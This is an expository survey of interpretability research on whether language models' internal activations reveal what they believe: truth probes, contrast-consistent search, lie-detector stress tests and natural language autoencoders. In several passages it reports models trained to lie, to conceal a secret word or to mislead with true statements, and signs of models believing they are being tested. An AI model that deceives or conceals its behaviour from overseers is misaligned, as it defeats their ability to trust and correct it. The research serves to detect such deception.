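Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe could combine a model's activations into an accurate verdict that plays no part in the model's answer.

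Control tasks can't show whether a model uses the information a probe finds. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for whether a running count was odd or even were almost perfectly accurate, while control probes stayed at chance. This is good evidence that the activations encode the information, but the model may not use it. The signal can also be very faint. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) probed a tiny model for the answers to questions it still got wrong. The probe was right 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing and 4.8% for a baseline that used the frequency of each answer. Lam-Muir warns that a classifier can draw on scattered partial information that the model's own computation doesn't use.

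To test whether a model uses the information its activations seem to encode, researchers change those activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. An equally large change in a random direction serves as a control, because any large enough change might alter the answer.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their trace suggested that the model represented Texas before it answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers had found these features in a substitute model trained to imitate Claude, but they observed the effect in Claude's own output. If their account had been wrong, replacing the feature would probably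 not have produced "Sacramento".

An intervention that leaves the model's answer unchanged is harder to interpret. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction from the activations does not test whether the information is necessary, because the same information may survive in other directions. A researcher can check for this by training a new probe after the removal. If the new probe still succeeds, the unchanged answer is weak evidence about whether the model uses the information.

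The answer margin avoids this difficulty because its sign determines the answer, so the model necessarily uses it. Villuri and colleagues describe their probes as correlational because they never intervened on what the probes detected. But they compared how well the model's final readout and the probe separated valid from invalid conclusions. In the 0.6B model, the averages for the two groups were 1.72 standard deviations apart on the readout and 2.28 on the probe. In the 4B model, the distance was 3.74 on both, so the probe's direction no longer separated the groups better than the one the model was already using.

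### Truth and the properties that accompany it

Even if a model uses a direction that separates true statements from false ones, that direction may represent something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that it could represent whether a statement is easy to verify online or whether most people believe it. If common belief and truth agree on 97 of 100 test statements, a probe that tracks common belief would score 97% but fail on the three where most people are wrong, which is where a truth detector would be most useful.

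They tested probes on LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model. After training on other subjects, a probe on the last layer correctly classified 82.6% of scientific statements, such as "The earth orbits the sun". A probe that detects truth should reverse its classification when a statement is negated, but this one was right about only 40.8% of the negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to only 52.6%.

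Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the first and p⁻ for the second. Training then reduces a loss with two parts:

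loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part rewards consistency, since exactly one of the two answers is right and their probabilities should add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by always giving 0.5, so the second part rewards confidence. Its penalty is 0.25 if the probe gives both texts 0.5, but only 0.01 if it gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The formula doesn't use the right answer. Before training, Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe would not simply detect the last word.

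Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after a correction that made the two answers equally frequent. A threshold correction of the kind that repaired the small model that always said YES can therefore close just over half of the gap between the raw answers and CCS.

A test with misleading prompts gave CCS stronger support. When the prompt included wrongly answered examples, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe stayed accurate even as the model's answers got worse, as premise 5 predicts, but the prompts did not mislead most of the other models.

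Levinstein and Herrmann got very different results when they applied CCS to plain statements and their negations. The probes had a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. Accuracy couldn't fall below 50%, because CCS doesn't identify which of its two groups is the true one and the experimenters count whichever choice scores better. On the last layer, the probe gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although about half of each were true. It had mostly learned to detect the negation, even after the experimenters subtracted the averages.

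Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem lies in the loss itself. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't favor a probe that tracks truth over one that tracks word counts.

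This proof shows that such probes exist but not that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues looked for them in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many CCS probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

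In a more realistic version, the prompt said that Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, thought the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. A sycophantic answer is poor evidence for a similar reason, but here the fault is in the probe, which was meant to replace the answer as evidence. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the label at the end of the text, without representing her opinion at all.

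Adding more rules of logic would not fix this. Levinstein and Herrmann note that the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it isn't both, must also equal one. Beliefs that a model attributes to a fictional character can be just as consistent.

Labels help a probe pick out the right information. Farquhar and colleagues trained probes on labelled reviews, and these worked well in all their experiments, so the activations still contained that information. But people can supply labels only where they already know the answer, and it is again hard to separate truth from what the labellers would accept.

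### Harder tests for truth probes

Research in 2025 and 2026 has done more to improve the tests than to resolve this ambiguity. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose a probe with more than two possible outputs, so it doesn't have to label every statement "true" or "false". Other researchers have looked for cases in which truth and the properties that usually accompany it do not occur together.

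Role-play is one such case. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight existing probes it tested failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers being compared came from the same character prompt. Comparing answers across different prompts is easier, because a probe can succeed by detecting the character.

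*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four ways of detecting lies. When models were prompted to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. Activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hold a belief and state the opposite. A language model that read these models' chain of thought was still right about 82% of the time, averaged over lies and honest statements. But Cooney had also used the chain of thought to confirm what the models believed, which favoured a detector that reads it.

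Asking a model directly works better than the argument for measuring internal states suggests. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models asked to classify their own statements as truthful or not reached an average AUROC of 0.82, even on lies they had been trained to tell. The best method, which reached 0.88, put the question to a version of the model with extra training in honesty. These models had not learned to defend their lies in other settings, and a model that had might be harder to catch by asking.

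Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because true statements can mislead. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. A seller does the same by saying that a car passed its last inspection without mentioning that the inspection was ten years ago.

### Translating activations into sentences

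A probe tests for one thing that its designers chose in advance. Some newer methods describe activations in ordinary language, so a researcher doesn't need to know what to look for. An activation oracle, for example, is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and is trained to answer any question about them, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

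Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in 2026. Šekrst and Geld describe how they work:

1. Researchers record an activation from one layer of the model they want to study.
2. A copy of that model, the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of a word and writes a short description.
3. A shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
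4. Training adjusts both copies to make the reproduction closer to the original.

The usual score compares the reconstruction with a system that always guesses the average activation:

share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of the average activation)

For three Claude models, the share was between about 0.6 and 0.8. This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries Claude had written of the text before each activation, and penalised it for moving far from that style.

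Researchers have used NLAs to find information that models did not state. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English-speaking users in another language, and the NLA descriptions referred to those users as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. In another test, an automated auditor using an NLA found the cause of a model's concealed behaviour without seeing the training data that had produced the behaviour.

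In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and used a natural language autoencoder to describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

Šekrst and Geld argue that such descriptions can identify an activation without explaining it. They imagine an NLA producing a description with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The mention of those words may be all the reconstructor needs. Someone could then replace the second claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score would change only insofar as the new wording changed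 the reconstruction, regardless of whether the claim was true.

Anthropic's own test fits this argument. Its researchers removed individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it most, but removing false claims related to the text worsened it more than removing unrelated false claims. The score therefore seems to depend on how close the claims are to the text's subject, with truth helping mainly because true claims are usually closest. The trends were noisy, and the test did not cover claims about what the model was doing.

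Other studies found a similar gap between identifying an activation and describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an experiment in which descriptions matched the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that, in an artificial setting where the experimenters knew the truth, verbalizers and reconstructors developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording.

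Researchers disagree about whether further training makes unsupported details more common in the descriptions. Anthropic reported a steady rate, while *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that further training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also increased the unsupported details. Its proposed remedy, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that would fit a description instead of reconstructing a single one. In models from three families, Flow-NLA kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

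The faithfulness of an activation's description therefore has to be checked, just as a chain of thought's does. Anthropic ran such a check while Claude was writing a couplet. The NLA's description indicated that Claude planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld propose running such checks on a sample of all claims about what an activation does.

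Some claims remain ambiguous even after such a check. NLA descriptions sometimes indicated that Claude believed it was being tested. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic or changed the relevant activations, these signs weakened or strengthened as expected. But an activation that correlated only with artificial wording would have produced the same results. Nobody has an independent record of what the model believed, whereas in concept injection the experimenter knows which concept was injected.

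A further problem with questions of fact is that the verbalizer is a full language model and can infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Suppose its description of Gemma's activations during the question about the B58 bus named Volvo as the maker. Gemma might have encoded the maker, or the verbalizer might have recognised the bus and supplied the name from its own training. To tell which, researchers could give the verbalizer activations from a model that had never learned who made the bus. If the description still named Volvo, the name would have to come from the verbalizer.
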